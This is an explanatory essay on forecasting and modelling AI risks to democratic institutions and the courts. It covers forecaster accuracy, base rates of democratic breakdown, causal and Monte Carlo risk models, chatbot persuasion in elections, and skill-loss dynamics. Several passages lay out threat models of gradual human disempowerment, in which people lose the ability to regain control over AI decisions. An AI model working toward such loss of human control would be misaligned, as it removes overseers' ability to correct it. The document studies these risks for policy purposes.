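A good track record would be a reason to trust one group of forecasters over another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the average individual did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

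Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

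Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk from AI. So the results so far don't show whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists about 2100.

Newer AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

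Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predicted score on one very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The same forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 points.

AI became capable faster than people predicted, but Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Institutions might likewise change no faster than predicted, so forecasts of harm aren't necessarily too low by an amount similar to the error in forecasts of AI capability. The record does support giving more weight to the panel's forecasts for rapid AI progress, including its 25 per cent probability for four or more authoritarian states.

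AI systems now forecast as well as the best people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems came first, second and fifth in a forecasting competition that ended in September 2026. But a claim about AI and the courts needs a conditional forecast, which estimates how many errors courts will make if they adopt a tool and how many if they don't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and specialists think they still trail top human forecasters on them. Even a perfect conditional forecast wouldn't show that the tool causes any extra errors, since the courts with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to buy it.

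### How often do democracies break down?

Past events offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. To calculate a base rate, a researcher counts the events and divides by the number of opportunities for them to happen. In Little and Meng's data on term limits, leaders managed to stay on in 34 of 234 cases, or 15 per cent, which gives a rough base rate for one kind of executive coup. The data cover countries with very weak courts as well as strong democracies, so the rate probably overstates the danger in strong democracies. A worldwide rate for military coups would have the same problem, because most of them happened in badly governed countries.

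Statisticians deal with this by estimating a separate hazard rate for each kind of country. A hazard rate is the probability that something happens in a given year, provided it hasn't happened already. If the yearly rate *h* stays the same, the probability over ten years is

1 − (1 − h)¹⁰

The political science site Good Authority describes a model that estimates the hazard of democratic breakdown from a country's income, growth, political history and neighbours. Its estimate for the United States in 2016 was less than 1 in 3,000. Taking it as exactly 1 in 3,000 gives:

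| Country | Yearly hazard | Over ten years, if the hazard stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Germany, 1932 | 2.6% | 23% |
| United States, 19th-century peak | 4% | 34% |
| Chile, 1972 | 6.8% | 50% |

German democracy collapsed in 1933 and Chile's in 1973, even though the model gave each a better than 90 per cent chance of surviving the next year. This doesn't prove the model wrong. If a country has a 3 per cent risk of breakdown in a given year, several breakdowns should occur across hundreds of such country-years.

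The ten-year figures assume that the hazard stays constant, which is least plausible when something new is putting pressure on a country. If the American hazard started at 1 in 3,000 a year and doubled every year, the chance of a breakdown within ten years would be about 30 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

Good Authority adds that no democracy has ever failed with a hazard as low as the American one. That is reassuring, but it also means that the model's data include no failures of this kind. Suppose 20 rich, long-established democracies have each gone 75 years without breaking down. Those 1,500 country-years are consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 500 a year. Any lower estimate relies on extending a pattern from poorer and younger democracies.

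In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) concluded from historical data that the probability of a democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, likewise found that rich democracies remain very likely to endure. But V-Dem's score for the United States fell steeply in 2025. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that a deeper reading of history would have revealed the danger of backsliding, especially in America.

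A country's democracy score can fall without its democracy breaking down, so the low estimates may still prove right. The estimated risk of breakdown depends on which past cases the United States is compared with. V-Dem's latest list of countries moving towards autocracy includes the United States and Britain, as Democracy Without Borders reports. Of the 27 countries on an earlier list that were democracies when their decline began, only nine were still democracies at the end of 2024, according to The Caravel's *Report Paints a Sobering Picture for the Future of Democracy*. The risk for the United States is therefore about 0.3 per cent over ten years based on rich democracies, or 67 per cent, over no fixed period, based on democracies in decline.

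The second figure is almost certainly too high. The list includes only countries that were still declining, so it leaves out any that had already recovered, and many of the countries on it were never rich or long established. Nobody has a formula for choosing between the two comparisons, and that choice affects the estimate far more than refining the statistics would.

If, as the expert panel forecasts, there is a 25 per cent chance that at least two of eight democracies become authoritarian by 2040, the average risk per country must be at least 6 per cent, however closely the countries' risks are linked. Over 14 years, that is a yearly hazard of about 1 in 220, roughly 14 times the American estimate for 2016. The panel's median expert must therefore think that rapid AI progress, or recent politics, has made the historical record a poor guide.

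### Following a decline as it spreads

An ordinary hazard model estimates a country's risk from its present condition. But damage to one institution can weaken another. If judges lose their independence, a government may find it easier to rig an election, and once it no longer fears elections, it may close newspapers. Zaytsev and colleagues tried to include these effects in their forecasts, using 15 V-Dem indicators for 139 countries over about 35 years.

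The model first estimates which indicators tend to predict later changes in others. It then uses these links to project all the indicators together, one year at a time, for five years. An indicator "fails" if it falls below the 20th percentile of its past values, and the risk is the probability that this happens at any point in the five years. If the model produced 1,000 possible paths for a country's elections indicator and 130 of them fell below the threshold, the risk would be 13 per cent.

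The researchers compared the path model with two simpler methods. It did better than a Cox model, a standard tool of survival analysis, on most of the indicators. Compared with a basic yearly hazard model, its extra complexity was worthwhile only for some institutions. The path model was much better for elected officials, direct votes, and local and regional government, but the basic model was better at predicting failures in clean elections and civil participation, apparently because the current score already contains most of the useful information.

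These probabilities describe a milder event than democratic breakdown. A country just above the threshold can "fail" through a tiny decline, and a path that dips below it for one year counts the same as one that never recovers. The model has no variable for AI. It could supply a baseline, the risk a country would face if the patterns of the past 35 years continued, but how much AI changes those patterns would have to be estimated separately.

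### Should governments act on these numbers?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A government that took the Delphi figures at face value would have to intervene drastically.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this would be a serious mistake. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers use the frequency of small asteroid impacts to help estimate the frequency of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI.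 The third is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while the median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent.

A good track record wouldn't help much either, they argue, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet it would take around a trillion forecasts to be confident of telling the two apart by their Brier scores.

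They suspect that the estimates are biased upwards, because people who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also object on political grounds that a state must justify restricting what people may do, and that a guess is not a justification. They don't object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record.

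This argument is weaker for institutions. Democracies have broken down many times, so there are past cases to count, even if people disagree about which ones to use. The problem with track records is also much smaller for probabilities that aren't tiny. If the true chance of each event is 10 per cent, about 100 independent questions are enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 10 per cent from one who says 20. Questions about institutions can supply such a record. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares experts' past predictions with what happened, focusing on 69 events that would be clearly bad for democracy. The predictions covered events such as an election dispute leading to violence that kills more than ten people.

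The argument is stronger for AI's contribution, because no country has yet replaced its officials and soldiers with machines, so there is no frequency to count. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another difficulty. Economists can describe a world with no effort to limit climate change, but it is hard to imagine AI developers making no effort to control their systems, since a controllable system is also a better product. It is therefore unclear what a forecast of the risk "without safeguards" would describe.

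Another reader, Aryeh Englander, replied on the site, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or that it would make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor claim both, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander asked whether those policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

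Defenders of forecasting argue that "negligible" also expresses a probability, and that a government that does nothing has in effect judged the risk to be low. Refusing to give a number only makes that judgement harder to examine. This seems to me a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't show that a particular estimate is good enough to justify a ban.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

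A government that can't give a precise probability can still use a range, such as "between 0.1 and 5 per cent a year". In the theory of imprecise probabilities, such a range means that the evidence doesn't favour any one value within it. Unlike a confidence interval around a best estimate, the range has no best estimate in the middle.

Averaging widely different estimates hides the disagreement between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The ordinary mean is about 10 per cent, and the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates) is about 1.5 per cent. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading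 when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. If both groups deserve equal trust, the ordinary mean is still the right probability to use when calculating expected harm, but reporting it alone would hide that neither group believes it.

A decision often doesn't require averaging the experts' estimates. Suppose a justice ministry can spend 2 million dollars a year on a backup system that would prevent a 500-million-dollar failure of the courts. The backup is worth buying if the yearly chance of failure is above 0.4 per cent. The ministry should buy it if the experts' estimates range from 1 to 10 per cent, and shouldn't if they range from 0.05 to 0.3 per cent, because in each case all the estimates lead to the same decision.

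A range of 0.1 to 5 per cent is harder to act on, because it includes the 0.4 per cent at which the decision changes. One approach is to compare the worst mistake possible under each choice. If the ministry buys the backup and the true chance is 0.1 per cent, it wastes an average of 1.5 million dollars a year. If it doesn't buy and the true chance is 5 per cent, it loses an avoidable 23 million a year on average, so buying is the safer choice. But suppose the only protection is to ban AI from the courts, at a cost of 20 million a year in slower trials. A needless ban would waste up to 19.5 million a year, while failing to impose a necessary one would cost at most 5 million, so under the same rule it is safer to leave the tools in place.

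## How is a causal model of such a risk built and given numbers?

A ministry that faces a range as wide as 0.1 to 5 per cent can sometimes narrow it by breaking the risk into steps. Hardly anyone can judge directly how likely AI is to change the result of an election, but researchers can measure how much a chatbot sways the people who talk to it, and pollsters can ask voters how often they talk to chatbots. A causal risk model joins such measurements into a chain or network that runs from an AI capability to a harm, with a number on each step that critics can dispute separately.

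### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted techniques from industries such as nuclear power and finance. They tested their method mostly on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their cyber lists allowed 560 combinations, which they cut to a handful by looking at past attacks and dropping implausible pairings.
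2. Break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate every part for a world without AI, using records and past cases.
4. Pick measurable signs of what an AI system can do, usually its results on a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a system that could complete a given task.
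6. Combine the answers into a range of possible yearly losses.

The parts multiply, so modest increases in several of them can greatly increase the total. Suppose 50 fraudsters each submit four forged contracts a year to a country's courts, judges accept 10 per cent of them, and each success costs the victim $20,000. The expected loss is 50 × 4 × 10% × $20,000 = $400,000 a year. If AI raises the number of fraudsters to 80, the attempts to six each and the success rate to 12 per cent, the loss almost triples to about $1.15 million, even though none of the parts has doubled.

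Modellers have to decide how many steps to divide the chance of success into. Experts find small steps easier to estimate, and a defender can see which step to block. But a list of steps will miss some routes to the harm that an expert might have allowed for in a single overall judgement. To keep their model simple, Murray and colleagues left out the usual allowance for unlisted routes, such as the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

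They also checked whether their reviewers were paying attention by sending one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though he was only one expert. The work is also slow, since a single model can take experts up to a month part-time.

### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying probabilities goes wrong when one cause affects several steps. Suppose an AI tool puts a false statement of law into a draft judgment. Caseloads are heavy in 40 per cent of weeks, and a judge misses the error half the time in a heavy week but only one time in ten in a normal week. Overall, the judge misses it 26 per cent of the time:

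0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

Now add an appeal judge who is just as careful and just as busy. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the error 0.26 × 0.26 = 6.8 per cent of the time. But if the same heavy weeks affect both of them, the figure is 10.6 per cent:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.106

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such relationships. Each uncertain fact, such as "caseload is heavy" or "judge misses the error", is a node. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. An analyst can also use the network to infer causes from effects. For example, a ministry investigating an error that a judge missed could update the probability that the caseload was heavy that week from 40 to 77 per cent (0.20 ÷ 0.26).

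Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty in a model's inputs. The modeller gives each input a range instead of a single value. A computer picks a value at random from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If the loss exceeds $1 million in 300 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability of such a loss is 30 per cent. In each run, Murray and colleagues take all the values from the same expert, so they don't combine one expert's pessimism about attackers with another's optimism about defences.

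The result can only be as accurate as the ranges used to calculate it. Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges cover uncertainty about averages but leave out variation between attacks. The method therefore probably underestimates total damage when a few enormous losses account for most of it.

### What happened when researchers tried it on cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, covering attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one model, which describes ransomware attacks on smaller companies. To get estimates for all nine models, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

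Estimated losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowered the average, so part of the decrease is probably an artefact.

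In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined, and some human estimates of the total increase were more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. The exercise is therefore better evidence that the method can show where estimates disagree than that it can resolve the disagreement. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

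### Could chatbots change the result of a national election?

A model of an election can be much simpler. If chatbots argue for one candidate, the change in that candidate's share of the vote is roughly

shift = share of voters reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts until polling day

Several large experiments measured the second and third inputs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model that argued for one side. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

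A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world debating champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations and could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

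Lin, Czarnek and colleagues came closer to a real vote by measuring preferences between candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Nature*, December 2025). The health site The Doctor Will See You Now reported the size of the shifts in preference, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reported how much of the American shift remained weeks later.

| Experiments | People | What changed | Effect at once | How much lasted |
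|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Views on policies | About 9 to 12 points for the leading models | 36–42% after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 | Views on policies | 12.9 points | 14% after about ten months |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Over 2,300 | Preference for a candidate | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | About a third after some weeks |
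| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 3,648 | Preference for a candidate | About 10 points | – |

None of these experiments measured reach, because the researchers recruited the participants themselves. For illustration, suppose that persuasive chatbots reach 5 per cent of voters, move them by 3 points, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts:

5% × 3 points × 0.4 = 0.06 points

In a country with 20 million voters, that is 12,000 votes. In a two-candidate race, each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by 24,000 votes, or 0.12 percentage points.

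### The same model with ranges

Each of the three inputs could be very different. Reach might be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, which is an assumption. The effect might be 1.5 to 10 points, the spread in the *Nature* study. The lasting share might be 0.14 for a conversation ten months before the vote, or close to 1 for a conversation the night before. Three runs of a simulation might look like this:

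| Run | Reached | Effect | Lasting share | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6 points | 0.3 | 0.036 points |
| 2 | 12% | 2 points | 0.2 | 0.048 points |
| 3 | 15% | 8 points | 0.6 | 0.72 points |

If each doubling within a range is equally likely, reach is as likely to be between 1 and 2 per cent as between 10 and 20 per cent. Over many runs, the median result is then 0.065 points, and nine runs in ten fall between 0.009 and 0.45. The average is higher, at 0.12 points, because a few high results, like the third run's, pull it up.

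Reach accounts for about 55 per cent of the spread in the results (measured on a scale where each doubling counts equally), and the other two inputs for a little under a quarter each. Reach has the largest share because it was given the widest range, but the 2026 experimenters also expect exposure to matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion. Reach is also the cheapest input to improve. If a survey established that it was close to 5 per cent, nine in ten runs would give results between about 0.02 and 0.27 points. The survey would need questions specifically about conversations in which a chatbot argued for a candidate, since a voter who asks one for the address of a polling station is unlikely to be persuaded.

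Whether such a shift matters depends on how close the election is. The table compares the simulated change in the gap between candidates with four actual results, three of them unusually close.

| Presidential election | Winning margin | Runs with a large enough change to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, 2021 | 0.25 points | 30% |
| South Korea, 2022 | 0.73 points | 7% |
| Poland, 2025 | 1.78 points | Under 1% |
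| France, 2022 | 17.1 points | None |

These percentages assume that all the chatbots favoured the losing side, so they aren't estimates of what happened. For an election whose margin isn't known yet, we can assume that any margin from 0 to 20 points is equally likely, and that chatbots are as likely to help the leader as the runner-up. The central estimate, a change of 0.12 points in the gap, would then alter about one result in 330. Averaging over all the simulated runs gives about one in 160, because a minority of runs have large shifts. Using only the central estimate would therefore miss about half the risk.

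### What the election model leaves out

A change in someone's rating of a candidate may not change their vote. A voter who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale will probably vote as before, while one who moves from 49 to 53 may switch. The arguments that change people's opinions may also differ from those that change their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but the strategies that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most.

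The experiments may overstate the effect of an ordinary encounter. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and those in the 2026 experiments typically talked with it for 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that long without being paid. Rival campaigns would also use chatbots, and their effects would partly cancel out. But if most voters used one company's model and it leaned towards one candidate, its influence would all go in the same direction.

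The 3.9-point American effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, so an advertisement's effect was about one point. On this rough comparison, an advertisement that reached 60 per cent of voters would shift the vote by about 0.6 points, and a chatbot that reached 5 per cent would shift it by about 0.2, before any of either effect faded.

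Studies of election results are unlikely to settle the matter. A poll would need about 2.7 million respondents for a margin of error of 0.06 points, and even then it wouldn't show what caused the shift. Finding no visible effect of AI on an election is good evidence against a shift of several points, but almost no evidence against the illustrative shift.

The model also counts only changed results, although an election can be damaged even when the result stays the same. Suppose the losing candidate gets 48 per cent of the vote, and a tenth of those voters conclude that AI stole the election. That is 4.8 per cent of all voters, 80 times the illustrative shift, and they could believe it even if chatbots hadn't changed a single vote. Voters may also end up worse informed. In the 2026 experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which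 persuaders had made things up.

A changed result is also not always a harm. Campaigns exist to persuade people, and the 2026 experimenters note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. If a chatbot replaced a dishonest leaflet with accurate arguments, the result might change and the election would be better. A modeller has to decide which kinds of persuasion count as harm before calculating how much harm there is.

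### Why slow harms fit the method badly

Unlike an election, many of the harms that Hartzog and Silbey or Kulveit and colleagues describe have no set date or clear outcome. If clerks gradually forget how to check a citation, for example, there is no attacker to count and no attempt that succeeds or fails. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their six steps work for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market.

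A standard Bayesian network can't represent feedback, because its arrows can't form a loop. For example, weak courts may lose public trust, a government may then cut their budgets, and smaller budgets may weaken the courts further. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this among the method's limits. A modeller can get round it by making a separate node for each variable in each year, so that the strength of the courts in 2027 affects trust in 2028. But three variables followed over ten years need 30 nodes, and somebody has to estimate how each depends on the ones before it.

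Defenders also change their behaviour, but the workshop's participants noted that most risk models are snapshots of one line of attack against one set of defences. This limitation matters even more over decades, since a country may replace its government several times while a slow harm develops. Chin recommends traditional risk techniques only for harms with a linear chain of causes, and whole-system analysis for harms with feedback.

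### Stocks and flows

Stock-and-flow models suit gradual change better. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, like water in a bath, and flows are the amounts that enter or leave it. Next year's stock is this year's stock plus the inflow minus the outflow.

Suppose a country has 1,000 clerks who can check a judgment without AI. Each year 8 per cent of them leave, and courts train 80 new ones, so the number stays at 1,000. Then the courts adopt a drafting tool and train only 40 a year. The number of clerks falls to about 720 after ten years and 590 after twenty, and eventually settles at 500, when 40 leave and 40 join each year.

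But experienced clerks train the new ones. If the number of trainees each year is 4 per cent of the clerks left to teach them, the first year looks the same, with 80 leaving and 40 arriving. About 660 clerks remain after ten years and 440 after twenty, and the number keeps falling towards zero.

After ten years the two versions differ by only about 50 clerks, which a ministry with poor records might not notice, but half the skill survives in one version and it eventually disappears in the other. The ministry could learn more by finding out who trains new clerks than by measuring the departure rate more precisely. It could also plan to restore training to 80 a year as soon as the number of clerks fell below 700. The number would then recover in either version, provided enough teachers were left.

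### Conditions for permanent disempowerment

Nobody has the data to fill in such a model for a harm as large as permanent human disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) instead sets out three steps that would have to happen: people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence over those decisions, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. The paper gives no probabilities and stresses that evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next. A government that delegates its tax assessments to AI has taken the first step, but it may still be able to switch the system off and rehire its inspectors.

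Readers can put their own numbers into this structure. Someone might give the transfer an 80 per cent chance by 2060, the loss of influence a 30 per cent chance if the transfer happens, and people being unable to recover control a 10 per cent chance if both have happened. Multiplying the three gives 2.4 per cent. Someone who agrees about the first two steps but puts the last at 60 per cent would get 14.4 per cent. They disagree only about whether people could recover control, and evidence on how institutions have regained lost powers could inform that question.

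A chain like this can also mislead. Each added step makes the product smaller, so rounding several almost certain steps down to 90 per cent understates the risk. And the result covers only one route. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves warn against a single formula for all existential risk, because misuse, accidents and competition work in different ways.

### An 8 per cent loss borrowed from elsewhere

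Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, goes further and puts numbers on the decline. The paper, whose full title ends "circa 2049", imagines governments that chase visible crises, hand more decisions to AI and lose the capacity to take them back. In its central equation, *C* is people's capacity to contest AI decisions, *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and *u* is 1 if people don't use their capacity and 0 if they do:

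C next year = C × (1 − δ × D − α × u)

Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 8 per cent, and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9 per cent. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years. This gives a number for Hartzog and Silbey's "half-life", which had none, but the two rates may not describe governments.

The supporting studies are about very different things from the claims they are cited for. Sahoo cites a psychology paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that complex skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month. Its title suggests the opposite, and short-term memory lasts for seconds. The source for the decline of professional expertise is a study of a reaction-time task. Sahoo cites a 1989 book for an 8 per cent yearly loss when Britain privatised prisons, but Britain's first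 modern private prison opened in 1992.

The units don't match either. Sahoo converts monthly skill losses of 5 to 20 per cent into a yearly loss of 8 to 12 per cent, but compounded over twelve months, the monthly losses would come to between 46 and 93 per cent. Some of the other figures describe losses per "task cycle" or per change of staff, which can be converted to yearly rates only if we know how often those events happen.

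Sahoo tests the model against American federal spending on prevention. According to the paper, this spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The fall averages 2.8 per cent a year, about a third of the assumed loss from delegation, and most of it came before governments could have delegated much to AI. Spending is also only a rough guide to capacity. The paper puts the 2007 figure at about 86 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent around $2.7 trillion that year.

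Sahoo does vary the rates in a sensitivity analysis:

| Loss from delegation | Loss from disuse | Years until the decline is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

The paper treats the result as robust because capacity passes the point of no return in every row. But the equation has no inflow to raise capacity, so any positive loss that continues for long enough takes it to zero. Changing the rates only changes when this happens. One of the paper's simulations shows capacity recovering after extensive reforms, which the printed equation can't produce.

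Adding a constant inflow would change the outcome. If governments rebuilt 4 per cent of their original capacity each year, capacity would level off at half its starting value with an 8 per cent loss, as the clerks did, and at about a quarter with a 17 per cent loss. It is unclear whether a quarter is enough to take back control, and the original equation obscures that question.

Modellers often have to borrow numbers, which is fine if the source measured something similar over a similar period. Evidence on how fast pilots lose manual flying skills might be a fair starting point for estimating how fast clerks who rely on a drafting tool lose their drafting skills. An estimate for a whole government would have to allow for recruitment, written procedures and retired officials who can come back. A ministry could collect better evidence by asking staff once a year to find errors in a document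 without AI, both in offices that have delegated the work to AI and in offices that haven't.

### Problems that modellers have not solved

The 2026 workshop concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but most of the problems that Jackson and colleagues list also apply to institutions. One is that a model's inputs may be correlated. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Most modellers assume that none of the inputs are related, as the election simulation did. If its three inputs rose and fell together perfectly, nine runs in ten would fall between 0.003 and 1.4 points instead of between 0.009 and 0.45.

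Another problem is that any set of scenarios leaves some out, so participants suggested that many current estimates are lower limits. Such an estimate can help a ministry compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because each new input needs evidence that may not exist. Some participants also worried about using language models as experts, because the approach is new and has little evidence behind it. Jackson and colleagues add that AI would then be helping to estimate its own dangers.

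The hardest problem is checking the model's estimate, because there are no past cases to compare it with when the catastrophe is unprecedented. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead. This suits institutions, because elections and trials happen often. An electoral commission, for example, could measure how many voters chatbots reach, though it couldn't rerun the election without chatbots to see whether they changed the result.

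The workshop also favoured building several models with different assumptions. These may give different estimates of a risk but still support the same policy. For example, Sahoo's equation and the version with an inflow differ on whether capacity disappears, but in both, slower delegation preserves more of it. A government that only has to choose between policies may not need to know which version is right.

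Some safeguards don't need an estimate. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for outcomes deemed unacceptable. An electoral commission could require paper ballots that people can recount by hand, whatever the estimated risk. These would give voters on the losing side a way to check the count, though they wouldn't stop a chatbot from persuading anyone.

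## How is a vague claim rewritten so that it can be checked?

Hartzog and Silbey list the rule of law first among the civic institutions that AI is "likely to destroy". An author doesn't need to be any more certain about the future to turn "AI is likely to destroy the rule of law" into a checkable forecast. The example below uses the imaginary country with 400 trial courts and a million cases a year, and all its numbers are illustrative.

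### Could two strangers agree on the outcome?

Forecasters check their wording with a clarity test, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard described in 1988. The wording passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but has no judgement of her own, could tell whether the event happened without asking what the author meant. A more practical test is whether two strangers with the same records would agree on whether it happened.

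*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that struggles to pass. It suggests asking several narrower questions instead, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

A question can be checkable and still fail to capture the original claim. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 24 experts and skilled forecasters which events would change their minds about the risk of human extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One expert described powerful AI systems "wrecking" institutions such as democracies while people failed to respond adequately. The resulting question sets two conditions, both to be met by 2030. An AI system must earn $100 million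 and pass some tests of ability, including an Atari game. At least one of five signs of social decline must also appear, such as a 30 per cent fall since 2022 in Europeans' trust in the police, the political system or the legal system. Another sign is a net movement of 2 million people from democratic to autocratic rule, as measured by V-Dem's scores.

Two strangers could probably agree on how to judge most of this question. But it doesn't require AI to have caused the decline, and it no longer mentions the inadequate response. Two million people is about one in 4,000 of the world's population, so a coup in one small country could be enough. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can fail to capture what its author was unsure about, and this question seems open to both.

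Another of the 75 questions is closer to the expert's worry that AI would lock many people out of some part of public life. The answer would be "yes" if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. AI itself must cause the harm. For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues note that American laws that disenfranchise people with felony convictions exclude about 2.5 per cent of the voting-age population.

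### Choosing a function and two indicators

"The rule of law" is too broad to measure as a whole. Hartzog and Silbey describe it loosely as predictable and transparent legal practices that stop the state from using power arbitrarily. In one of their examples, the tax office tells someone that they owe $100,000 but can't explain how its AI system calculated the amount. The taxpayer is in the same position as the defendant whose sentence an AI system calculated. So a sensible function to measure is giving the losing party reasons it can challenge. "AI" can be narrowed to tools that draft judgments, since a chatbot that advises litigants would affect the courts differently.

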